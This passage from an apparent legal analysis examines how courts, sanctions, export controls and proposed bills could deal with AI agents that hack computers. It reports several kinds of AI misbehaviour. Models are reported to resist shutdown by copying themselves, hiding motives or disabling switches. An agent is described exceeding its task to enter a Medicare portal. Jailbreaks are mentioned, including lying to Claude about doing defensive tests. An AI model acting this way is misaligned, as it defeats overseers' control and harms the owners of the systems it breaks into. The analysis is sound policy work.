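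| Power and American legal basis | What the applicant or agency must show | Must it name an owner? | Weakness when copies run in several countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server seizure (Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 41) | Probable cause that the server holds evidence of a crime or is property used in one | No | The warrant has no force abroad |
| Remote-access warrant (Rule 41(b)(6)) | The same, plus a concealed location or damaged computers in at least five federal districts | No | Searching a foreign computer may break that country's law |
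| Civil order affecting hosts or registries (courts' power to grant injunctions) | A probable legal wrong and irreparable harm | No | Foreign companies may ignore it |
| Civil forfeiture (mainly 18 USC 981) | That the property is more likely than not the proceeds of crime, or has another link the statute covers | No | A surviving copy may spend the money first |
| Sanctions (International Emergency Economic Powers Act) | A declared emergency and a target within the president's order | A foreign interest in the property is necessary | Foreign hosts with no American business can carry on |
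| Export-control letter (Export Control Reform Act) | For example, an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence | Only the provider | No effect on copies already published |

### Seizing the servers

A search warrant concerns a place or a thing, so police can get one without a suspect. In *Zurcher v. Stanford Daily* (1978), the US Supreme Court upheld a police search of a student newspaper's offices for photographs of people who had attacked officers, although nobody suspected the newspaper of anything. Police can likewise search a hosting company that isn't a suspect. Rule 41 also defines property to include information, so a warrant can cover the AI agent's files as well as the machine it runs on.

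A judge would probably issue a warrant in case C even though the operator may have committed no offence. Probable cause requires only a fair probability, and stolen weapons documents on a server rented under a false name should be enough.

Investigators should copy a running server before they switch it off. Its working memory may contain passwords, cryptocurrency wallet keys and the operator's original instructions, all of which can be lost at shutdown. In case C, those instructions could be the only evidence of whether the operator was a spy.

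The three servers are in three countries, so police need three warrants and must carry them out at the same time. Otherwise the AI agent could copy itself elsewhere from whichever server was still running. Police have done something similar against botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers under one controller. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries acted together against Emotet, a botnet that criminals used to spread other malicious programs. The authorities took over its servers and used them to send infected computers a file that removed Emotet that April.

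Each extra copy of an agent makes it less likely that police will remove them all. If police have a 90 per cent chance of removing any one copy, and the chances are independent, they have about a 73 per cent chance of removing all the copies when there are three (0.9³) and about a 12 per cent chance when there are twenty.

### Remote-access warrants

Investigators who do not know where a server is may want to search it over the internet. American judges used to have little power to allow this outside their own districts. In 2015 the FBI used a single warrant from a judge in Virginia to search more than 8,000 computers in 120 countries and identify visitors to Playpen, a child-abuse website that concealed its users' locations. Many courts later held that the judge had lacked the authority to issue the warrant.

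Rule 41(b)(6), in force since December 2016, provides that authority within the United States. A judge can approve a remote search if somebody has used technology to conceal the computer's location. A judge can also approve one in an investigation of damage under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act if the damaged computers are in five or more federal districts, so the FBI can deal with a botnet under one warrant instead of dozens.

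In April 2021, the FBI used the botnet provision to remove back doors that hackers had left on Microsoft Exchange email servers. It sent a command through each one that made the server delete the back door, and did this on hundreds of American machines without the owners' consent. The FBI only had to make reasonable efforts to tell the owners. Rule 41 mentions seizing and copying information, but not deleting it, so the operation depended on treating deletion as part of the seizure.

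In case C, the concealment provision would apply if the AI agent hid its location by relaying its traffic through other people's accounts. The botnet provision fits less well, because the rented servers are undamaged and copying the contractor's files may not count as damage. Deleting the agent would also be less reliable than deletion was in 2021, when the FBI knew exactly which file to remove and how. An AI agent may consist of a model, ordinary scripts and its own notes, with different file names on each server.

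The rule gives American judges no authority over computers abroad, but investigators who can't locate a machine may search a foreign one by accident. Other governments can object to searches of computers on their territory. In 2000 the FBI lured two Russian hackers to Seattle, recorded a password that one of them typed, and used it to download files from servers in Russia. An American court admitted the evidence. Russia's security service responded by charging one of the FBI's investigators with hacking.

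Since 2021, a data disruption warrant has let Australia's federal police alter or delete data to frustrate an offence. They need a foreign official's consent if the data is abroad, but not if they are working from Australia and cannot reasonably determine where it is. The offence must generally carry at least three years in prison, which excludes basic unauthorised access but includes espionage.

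### Orders to hosts and domain registries

The quickest remedy may be for the defence contractor to ask the host to suspend the account, which a host can usually do without a court order if the customer opened it under a false name. The contractor should not break into the rented servers to delete the AI agent, since that would also be unauthorised access.

If a host or registry will not act without an order, the victim can sue unknown defendants, whom American courts call John Does. In 2010 Microsoft sued 27 John Does over Waledac, a botnet that sent spam, and a federal court in Virginia ordered Verisign, which runs the .com registry, to cut off 277 domains. The next year the Justice Department sued 13 John Does over Coreflood, a program that stole banking passwords. The court in that case let the government replace the criminals' servers with a server of its own and send infected American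 computers a command to stop running the program.

These lawsuits accused the unknown defendants of deliberate wrongdoing. A claimant in case C would have less evidence of that, but a judge would probably infer it from the false name, especially with nobody in court to argue otherwise.

The more serious problem is technical. Waledac and Coreflood depended on commands from a controller, so cutting the connection left the infected computers idle. An AI agent that plans its own steps can continue without commands, and it may not use a domain name. A court order to a registry might therefore take down the website where the documents appeared without stopping the agent. An order to the hosts would be much more useful, but some hosts attract customers by ignoring foreign courts.

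### Taking the money

Suppose the operator in case C left the AI agent a cryptocurrency wallet to renew the server rental. In American civil forfeiture the property is the defendant, hence case names like *United States v. 280 Virtual Currency Accounts*. The government publishes a notice, and anyone who wants the property back must file a claim under penalty of perjury stating their interest in it, so an operator who claimed the wallet would become traceable.

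Money that the operator earned honestly is not the proceeds of a crime, even if it later paid for one. The government would need a forfeiture statute that covers property used to commit the offence. Section 2323 of title 18 covers such property in trade-secret theft, so it could apply if the contractor's documents were trade secrets and someone stole them with the required intent.

To recover cryptocurrency after winning in court, the authorities need either the wallet's private key or the help of a company that can freeze the funds. In 2021 the FBI obtained the key to a wallet that held part of the ransom paid by Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, and recovered about $2.3 million. CryptoHow's *Binance-hack* (2026) reports that an American judge approved a much larger seizure, of $1.2 billion, after North Korean hackers stole more than $6 billion from the exchange Binance in October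 2026.

Seizing a server could give investigators the key to the AI agent's cryptocurrency, but copies of the agent on other servers may have the same key, so investigators would have to move the money at once. British police have had wider powers to seize cryptocurrency since 2024 and do not have to arrest anyone first.

### Sanctions and Tornado Cash

Sanctions do not require a criminal conviction. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the president can declare an emergency over a foreign threat and block property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. Americans then cannot legally deal with that property. In August 2022, the Treasury's sanctions office tried to use this power against software by sanctioning Tornado Cash.

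Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. A user deposits a fixed sum in a shared pool and later withdraws it to a new address by proving mathematically that they made one of the deposits, without revealing which. The pools are smart contracts, programs that run automatically on a blockchain. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change most of them. A court later wrote that such a contract "cannot be altered or removed from the blockchain", as quoted in the Yale Journal on Regulation. The Treasury said criminals had laundered more than $7 billion through the service, including money North Korea had stolen.

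Six users of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash sued over the Treasury's sanctions on it. On 26 November 2024, in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, the Fifth Circuit held that the Treasury had exceeded its authority. *Fifth Circuit Holds that OFAC May Not Maintain Sanctions on Cryptocurrency Mixer* (Levin, McDonald and colleagues) explains that the ruling depended on the word "property" in the sanctions statute. The court accepted that criminals might use Tornado Cash, but reasoned that nobody could own its unchangeable smart contracts or exclude other people from using them (Greenberg Traurig, 2024). The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

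Prosecutors charged the developers instead. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the central question in the American trial of Roman Storm was whether people who create such software can be criminally liable for what others do with it. In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to evade sanctions. The judge has set a retrial on those two charges for 26 April 2027, and Storm has asked for an acquittal, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). The DeFi Education Fund, a group that lobbies for decentralised finance, says the conviction carries a maximum sentence of five years.

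A Dutch court went further in May 2024, when it convicted another developer, Alexey Pertsev, of money laundering and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. The court reasoned that Tornado Cash worked as its makers had designed it to, so they were responsible for what it did. Pertsev appealed, and in February 2025 a court released him under electronic monitoring so that he could prepare his case. The third developer, Roman Semenov, was still at large when the jury convicted Storm.

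An AI agent on rented servers is in one way an easier target than Tornado Cash, because it runs on particular machines that their owners can switch off and that somebody has to pay for. Tornado Cash's contracts run on a blockchain held by thousands of computers, so no single host can delete them, and the users pay the running costs. *Van Loon* offers little protection to any particular copy of an agent, because the host can exclude everyone from the server. The ruling also does not affect search warrants, because Rule 41 has its own definition of property.

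The court's reasoning fits published model weights better, because nobody can stop people from using copies they have already downloaded. But the developer may claim copyright or rely on licence terms, so a court might still find an owner.

Case C also differs from Tornado Cash because there may be no guilty user to sanction. Tornado Cash's contracts do the same thing every time, and a person decides to put stolen money into them. The Treasury could always sanction that person. An AI agent can move to another server and choose its own victims. If nobody knows the operator's nationality, the Treasury would also struggle to show a foreign interest in the wallet or the software.

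The developers' positions also differ. Storm and his colleagues ran a website through which people used the mixer, and prosecutors could point to what they did after learning that criminals were using it. The developer of a general-purpose open-weight model may have no contact with its users after publication. The Dutch court's reasoning would be hard to apply to such a developer, since the model was not designed to break into a defence contractor.

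### Cutting off the model: June 2026

In June 2026 the US government took two AI models offline within hours without accusing anyone of a crime. Its target was a known company, but the episode is the best available test of stopping an AI agent through its model's provider.

On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department told the company it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to that model or to Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the deadline for compliance at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), this meant recalling a product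 used by hundreds of millions of people.

The Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that the letter cited a fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. A dispute over a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards, lay behind the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable. Anthropic answered that the demonstration had found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find.

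Commerce let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. DW reports that Anthropic had made several security commitments in return. An official later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce impose a licence requirement on one company privately and immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the department has regularly used such letters to restrict chip sales to particular buyers, but never on anything like this scale. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds: a statutory power to set interim controls on emerging technology, and a regulation on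 exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. The regulation concerns specific countries, so it is a strange basis for excluding Canadians.

It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as exporting it, since the user receives answers but never the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that under Commerce's rules, potential access to a technology does not count as its release. Mayer Brown adds that the department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. The government's best reply was that rivals can train a copy of a model on its answers, but the rules don't treat ordinary software as released merely because someone could laboriously reconstruct its source code. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew the order.

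Whatever its legality, the order worked because every request to the two models went through systems run by Anthropic or its partners. If the AI agent in case C sent each step of its work to a commercial model, the provider could stop it by closing one account, without shutting out anybody else. But the agent might keep running if its operator had programmed it to switch models automatically. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to identify automated tools that called the suspended models and consider rerouting them, and noted that Claude Opus 4.8 was still available.

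None of this works against an open-weight model on a rented server, because the agent never contacts the developer. Rozenshtein notes that export law applies most naturally to weights, since they are the technology itself. But the export regulations generally exempt software that its maker has published. The Biden administration's short-lived rule on advanced model weights had the same exemption. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) reports that American open-weight models are also exempt from the Trump administration's voluntary safety reviews. Even if Congress removed every exemption, an order to the developer could stop future downloads from its own site but not recall the copies people already have.

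Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Once a model has been published, the obvious chokepoint is computing power, because large models need expensive chips. On 15 November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips (which it calls "super intelligence" chips), including those in third countries' data centres (BIS, 2026). The rule is meant to stop customers from evading existing limits on chip exports. If it leads data centres to check their customers more carefully, it could also make it harder to rent powerful servers under a false name. However, an AI agent built on a smaller model could run on ordinary hardware.

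## Judging the proposed changes to the law

Since July 2026, members of Congress, the Australian government and legal scholars have promoted many ways to deal with AI agents that break into computers. This section judges each proposal by whether it fixes a step at which existing law fails. In case A, immunity and extradition law protect people whose guilt may be easy to prove. In case B, nobody has the guilty mind that hacking offences require, and in case C there is no defendant. Most of the proposals address case B, and none of those in the table had become law by early December 2026.

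| Proposal | What it would repair | Case it helps most | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act (US) | The need to prove intentional access | B | Announced in October |
| CLAIM Act (US) | The need to prove carelessness in a civil claim | B | Draft |
| SAFE AI Act, liability part (US) | Claims by strangers over unintended acts | B | Discussion draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Evidence, and the power to stop the software | B | Introduced in July |
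| New regulator and possible new offence (Australia) | The need for a guilty employee | B | Government plan |
| Strict criminal liability | The mental element | B | Scholarly proposal |
| Compulsory registration | Tracing | C, if hosting companies enforce it | Mainly scholarly |
| Legal duties or personality for AI agents | The missing offender | B | Scholarly proposal |
| AI agents designed to obey the law | Nothing afterwards; it aims to prevent the intrusion | B | Scholarly proposal |
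| Universal jurisdiction | A court's power to hear the case | C, slightly | Scholarly proposal |

### Making carelessness a hacking crime

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. It would make operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The bill would do this by amending the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), according to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). Developers would be liable if they knew or should have known that their agent could hack and had not taken reasonable precautions. Operators would be liable if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. Both the US attorney general and state attorneys general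 could bring cases.

"Should have known" is a negligence standard, so the developer rule would remove the main obstacle to prosecuting case B. OpenAI developed the model that entered the Medicare portal, knew that its models could hack, and ran this one without its usual public safeguards. The operator rule is less clear. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) describes it as liability for "reckless deployment", which would require only that the operator consciously took an unjustified risk. If a prosecutor also had to prove knowledge of what the agent would do, the rule would add little to current law. The word "loss" would help in either case. The CFAA already counts the cost of investigating an intrusion as loss, so it might not matter that an agent had only copied files.

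The bill could also affect extradition, though its sponsors have not publicised this. If Australia asked for an American engineer who had recklessly let an AI agent into a hospital's network, the request would probably fail now because the US has no matching crime. The new offence could provide one if it carried more than a year in prison. It could not apply to conduct in the summer of 2026, because the US Constitution forbids retrospective criminal laws.

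Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official, doubts that amending the CFAA would help, since such statutes are supposed to be neutral about technology. Congress could answer this objection by punishing anyone who recklessly causes a program of any kind to enter a computer without authorisation. But that would also cover a company whose faulty update contacted the wrong servers, and Johnson notes that security specialists have long criticised the CFAA as too broad. Unlike ordinary software, an AI agent can pick a target that nobody gave it, so naming AI agents in the statute, though untidy, seems better than making ordinary software bugs possible crimes.

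Security researchers have more reason to worry. Many now use AI agents to look for flaws in software, and an agent can stray beyond the systems it was meant to test. The Justice Department has a policy, which Bailey helped to develop, against prosecuting good-faith research, but it would not bind the state attorneys general who would gain new powers under the bill. Supporters can rightly answer that a researcher who confined the agent properly took reasonable precautions, but the researcher might have to prove that to a jury in a state with an election approaching. Congress could remove most of the danger by writing the good-faith policy into the bill.

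Kash Patel, the FBI director, would pursue only people who create models in order to commit crimes. That limit is somewhat persuasive when the penalty is prison, which Murphy has said executives could face. It is hard to justify jailing an engineer over a danger the engineer never thought of, and the developer rule seems to allow it. But Patel's approach would also exempt people who were reckless, meaning they saw a serious risk to others and took it anyway, and criminal law commonly punishes such people. A better bill would require recklessness for the crime and keep negligence as the standard for the civil claims.

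The developer rule is hardest to apply to open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards. The Taiwanese report mentions that Mindgard, a British security company, bypassed the safeguards of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and had it produce instructions for cyberattacks and assassinations. It adds that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, which they say strengthen defenders. If a "reasonable" safeguard is one that nobody can remove, the bill comes close to banning open-weight models. If the model only needs to have safeguards on the day of release, the developer in case C will usually escape liability. Courts could set a standard between these two that depends on how dangerous the model is, but developers would not learn whether they had met it until after release.

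### Paying for harm without proof of fault

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act in early October. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with a similar aim, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). That description closely matches case B.

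The imaginary company whose runs end in a break-in one time in a thousand shows what strict liability adds. Proper isolation costs it $100 a run and cuts the expected loss to others from $500 a run to $50. Under the law of negligence, a company that pays for isolation owes nothing for the break-ins that still happen. Over ten thousand runs, there will be about one of these:

10,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1 break-in, costing its victim $500,000.

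Under the CLAIM Act, the company would pay that cost. It would buy the isolation under either negligence or strict liability, since isolation costs less than the break-ins it prevents. But strict liability would also make it drop some runs. If a run is worth $120 to the company, isolation costs $100 and the remaining risk is $50, the run costs $30 more than it is worth. Under negligence law, the company would still go ahead, because it wouldn't have to pay for the remaining risk.

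*Law at the Speed of AI*, by Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), warns that strict liability will impede the use of AI agents unless companies have some practical means of managing and insuring the risk. Insurers are struggling with it. But the risk already exists, and at present it falls on strangers, who know much less about it than the company does. Congress could cap the liability and require insurance up to the cap, as it did for nuclear power stations. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reports a narrower proposal from Paul Ohm, the Georgetown law professor. Ohm would impose strict liability for deaths and serious physical injuries linked to an AI-related cyber incident, and give other victims of an AI agent's attack a right to sue under the CFAA. Under that proposal, Services Australia would have to rely on the right to sue, since the Medicare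 break-in injured nobody.

An older bill addresses how to sue a foreign company, which the CLAIM Act may leave open. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, published in 2025, covers harm by both developers and deployers. It would also require foreign AI providers to register a legal agent in the United States, on whom a claimant could serve a lawsuit. This would help against a foreign start-up with American customers, but a contractor that ran AI agents for a foreign ministry would be unlikely to register.

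Krook would go further and apply strict liability in criminal law. Users, and people whom AI agents hire for errands, would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and developers for public harm and systemic risks. This would close the gap in case B completely, because the prosecutor would no longer need to prove a guilty mind. But it would also convict people who had done nothing wrong. The law already punishes drivers for speeding whether or not they knew they were speeding, but usually with a modest fine. Strict liability might likewise be acceptable for fining a company, but not for imprisoning someone for an offence resembling espionage. Foreign courts would also be reluctant to extradite anyone for an offence that requires no proof of fault if their own law required intention.

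Krook's proposal to punish people who knowingly bypass an AI model's guardrails is more promising. In case A, the attackers told Claude that they were running defensive tests. Lying to a model to get past its safeguards is deliberate, and prosecutors could use the provider's records to prove it even if the intrusion failed. The offence would need an exception for researchers who test safeguards with the developer's permission, and perhaps also for those who test without it.

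### The White House alternative

The Trump administration says it prefers lawsuits to new rules. Stanciuc quotes Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, as telling Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". This principle is a good argument for the CLAIM Act, but under present law a creator who took reasonable care often owes nothing. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that there may be nobody to hold liable today when an AI agent does something for which a person could be prosecuted.

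On 29 September the White House issued an executive order on what it calls super intelligence and announced an accord with AI companies, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The accord says that every company is responsible for developing its technology safely and calls for "layers of controls and audits". President Trump called it "morally binding", which lawyers would take to mean that nobody can enforce it directly. An executive order cannot create a crime or change the mental element of an existing one. On 9 October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force told companies to report incidents and repair the harm, and warned that it would not tolerate delay.

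The accord could still have some legal effect. If a company publicly promises controls and does not build them, the Federal Trade Commission could use the broken promise as evidence in a deception case. The promises may also help a victim show which precautions the industry considered normal, and so prove carelessness. They don't help in cases A and C, because neither a foreign intelligence service nor a missing operator has signed the accord.

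### Off switches and incident records

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in late July, would require developers to be able to shut down their models immediately. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* adds that senior officials, including the secretaries of commerce and homeland security, could order a company to slow or stop a system they judged capable of catastrophic harm. According to Katie Couric Media's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI "Kill Switch" Bill After OpenAI Security Scare*, the bill covers companies that make at least $500 million a year from AI and models that took at least $100 million of computing power to develop. Fines could reach $20 million a day. In August, Lieu was urging Congress to pass the bill before the end of the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026).

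A shutdown switch would have made no difference to the Medicare break-in. OpenAI could presumably have stopped the AI agent at any time, but nobody there knew that it needed stopping. Officials would not have ordered a shutdown either, because reading a statistics portal's program files is far from catastrophic. In case C, the developer's switch would not work on copies that other people had downloaded. Semafor adds that models may resist being switched off by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and researchers have caught them trying all three. The drafters were aware of this problem. According to Virtualization Review (2026), the bill's text covers interference with shutdown instructions and evasion of monitoring, but requiring a switch that works on such a model does not ensure that developers can build one.

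The bill's reporting and record-keeping provisions suit case B better than its more dramatic ones. Companies would have to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and keep forensic records, including the model's weights and its telemetry, the automatic record of what a system did. At present the potential defendant decides what to look for and when to tell the victim. A duty to keep the records would make it much easier to find out whether anyone intended a break-in, though it would not prove that anyone did.

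The Stop Rogue AI Act, described in Sabin (2026), *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*, would have the federal standards agency write guidance on running AI agents securely, including keeping logs that show any tampering. This guidance would help victims who sue for negligence, although it looks weak beside a fine of $20 million a day. Victims now have trouble showing what a careful company does with a research agent that needs the internet. They could use the published guidance to show this, even if no statute required companies to follow it.

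### Australia's regulator

On 10 November the Australian government announced plans for an AI safety regulator. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on AI companies that breached mandatory safety and security duties, refused independent checks of their models, or failed to report cybersecurity incidents to the government quickly. The government's AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks.

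A regulator could enforce these duties without proving a guilty mind. If the rule required notice within three days, for example, the regulator could prove OpenAI's breach by showing that its security team had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August but the company wrote to Services Australia only on 10 September. It would not have to prove what any researcher intended, or settle the argument about corporate culture under Part 2.5 of the Criminal Code.

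The possible new criminal offence is more ambitious. The government's review suggested punishing a company that develops an AI model which "engages in harmful conduct" if the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Unlike Britain's failure-to-prevent offences, this one would depend on the model's conduct rather than on a person having committed an underlying crime, so it addresses the right gap in the law. Tony Burke, the minister for cybersecurity, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The comparison with a gun is apt because people who handle guns have a duty to check whether they are loaded.

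Parliament would have to define "harmful conduct". Prime Minister Albanese described the direct implications of the Medicare incident as minor, which a defence lawyer could cite to argue that the incident did not meet the definition. The suggested offence also concerns developers, so an operator who recklessly ran somebody else's model might fall outside it. Because the offence would apply to companies, it would not give Australia anyone to extradite. Californian courts do not enforce foreign fines, so the regulator's real power over an American company would come from the company's wish to do business in Australia.

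California has already passed two laws on audits and independent safety assessments, Senate Bill 813 and Assembly Bill 1405, according to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals. Like the Australian duties, they concern precautions. Audits may prevent some break-ins, but they don't determine who pays for the damage when one still happens.

### Tying every AI agent to a person

Registration is the main solution scholars propose to the problem of tracing. Schnader proposed a compulsory registry of AI systems in 2019, and Arbel and colleagues would register human-owned companies run by AI agents. In the most detailed plan, by Blycha and colleagues, each AI agent would be registered to an identified person or company. Each time the agent tried to act, software would check whether the legal terms attached to it allowed the action. Organisations would admit only registered agents to their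 systems, and cancelling a registration would end the agent's authority to act.

In case B, registration might have let Hugging Face learn within minutes, instead of after five days, whose models were attacking it. But an agent that breaks in with stolen credentials might not present its own registration. Blycha and colleagues accept that the system is limited by participants outside it, and they regard unregistered agents that can copy themselves as a serious danger. Case C involves such an agent. Registration would help there only if running a powerful AI agent without it became difficult, which depends on the companies that rent out servers. Requiring those companies to verify their customers would achieve much of the benefit without a registry.

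Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act in Congress on 21 July (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026), the same day OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The bill includes a small registry. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* explains that the Federal Trade Commission would keep a list of approved sellers of AI agent software. The bill is mainly about shopping, banking and social media. A summary from the Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) says that AI agents would act with "a duty of loyalty to their user". That duty would protect a customer whose shopping assistant secretly favoured one retailer, but it would not protect third parties, and the Medicare agent's fault was that it was too loyal to its task.

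### Duties and personality for the software itself

Some scholars would give AI agents legal personality, so that a victim could sue the agent and collect from assets held in its name. The law has treated companies as persons for centuries, but a guilty company normally has a guilty human behind it and investors who want to keep its assets, whereas an AI agent may have an empty account and nothing to lose. Its owner might even use its legal personality to avoid liability, like a parent company that runs its riskiest tests through a subsidiary. Schnader would therefore require a human to control any such legal person, and Krook considers criminal liability for AI agents unsatisfactory on practical grounds. Legal personality would add little in case C, where the state can already seize the agent's wallet through civil forfeiture, and it would not make software extraditable.

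Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors make a more limited proposal in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They want the law to impose duties on AI agents without necessarily giving them rights, and to require developers to design agents that refuse to break important laws, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. They argue that this is now realistic because current models can read and reason about laws written in ordinary language, so nobody has to translate each statute into code.

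A rule that AI agents must obey the law fits the Medicare break-in well. An agent that followed hacking law would have reported that the figures were not public and stopped. The rule is less reliable in case A, because an agent can obey the law only as far as it knows the facts, and the attackers lied about those. An intelligence service's spying may be lawful at home and a crime in the country it targets, so the rule also has to specify whose law agents must obey. The operator in case C could retrain an open-weight model to ignore the rule.

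Duties for AI agents might also help prosecutors. If an agent could itself break hacking law, a prosecutor in case B would have an offender, and might be able to hold the company responsible for the agent's offence as for an employee's. But courts would need a test for when software intends something. They might use the plans that agents write as they work, though these do not always accurately explain why an agent acted. Until there is a better test, a duty on the developer to build a law-abiding agent is easier to enforce than a duty on the agent.

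### Spies, immunity and borders

Schnader's other main proposal is universal jurisdiction over malicious autonomous systems that hide their links to a person or state. Universal jurisdiction lets any country try certain crimes, such as piracy, wherever they happened and whoever committed them. It suits piracy because no state governs the high seas. Servers, however, are always in some country, which can already seize them, and the defence contractor's own country can already prosecute a theft from its network. Case C fails because there is no defendant, and giving more courts jurisdiction would not change that. The proposal might help if an operator turned up in a country with no other connection to the case and no extradition treaty, but it would not allow police to search a server abroad.

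None of the bills discussed here is designed to change espionage law, which is probably wise. A spy differs from a trespasser in having the purpose of helping a foreign power, and an espionage offence that did not require that purpose would put careless engineers in the same category as spies such as Aldrich Ames.

The bills' omission of immunity is harder to defend. None of them would change the rule that protects a foreign state from an American lawsuit when it hacks a computer in Maryland from abroad. Congress could change that by amending the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act to cover intrusions into computers in the United States, wherever the operators are. This would help victims in case A more than all the kill switches and registries combined, although collecting the money would remain difficult. The obstacle is that American intelligence agencies also break into foreign computers,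 and other countries could open their courts to those victims in return. Diplomatic immunity and extradition depend mostly on treaties, which Congress cannot rewrite alone, and China and Russia have no reason to surrender their own officers.
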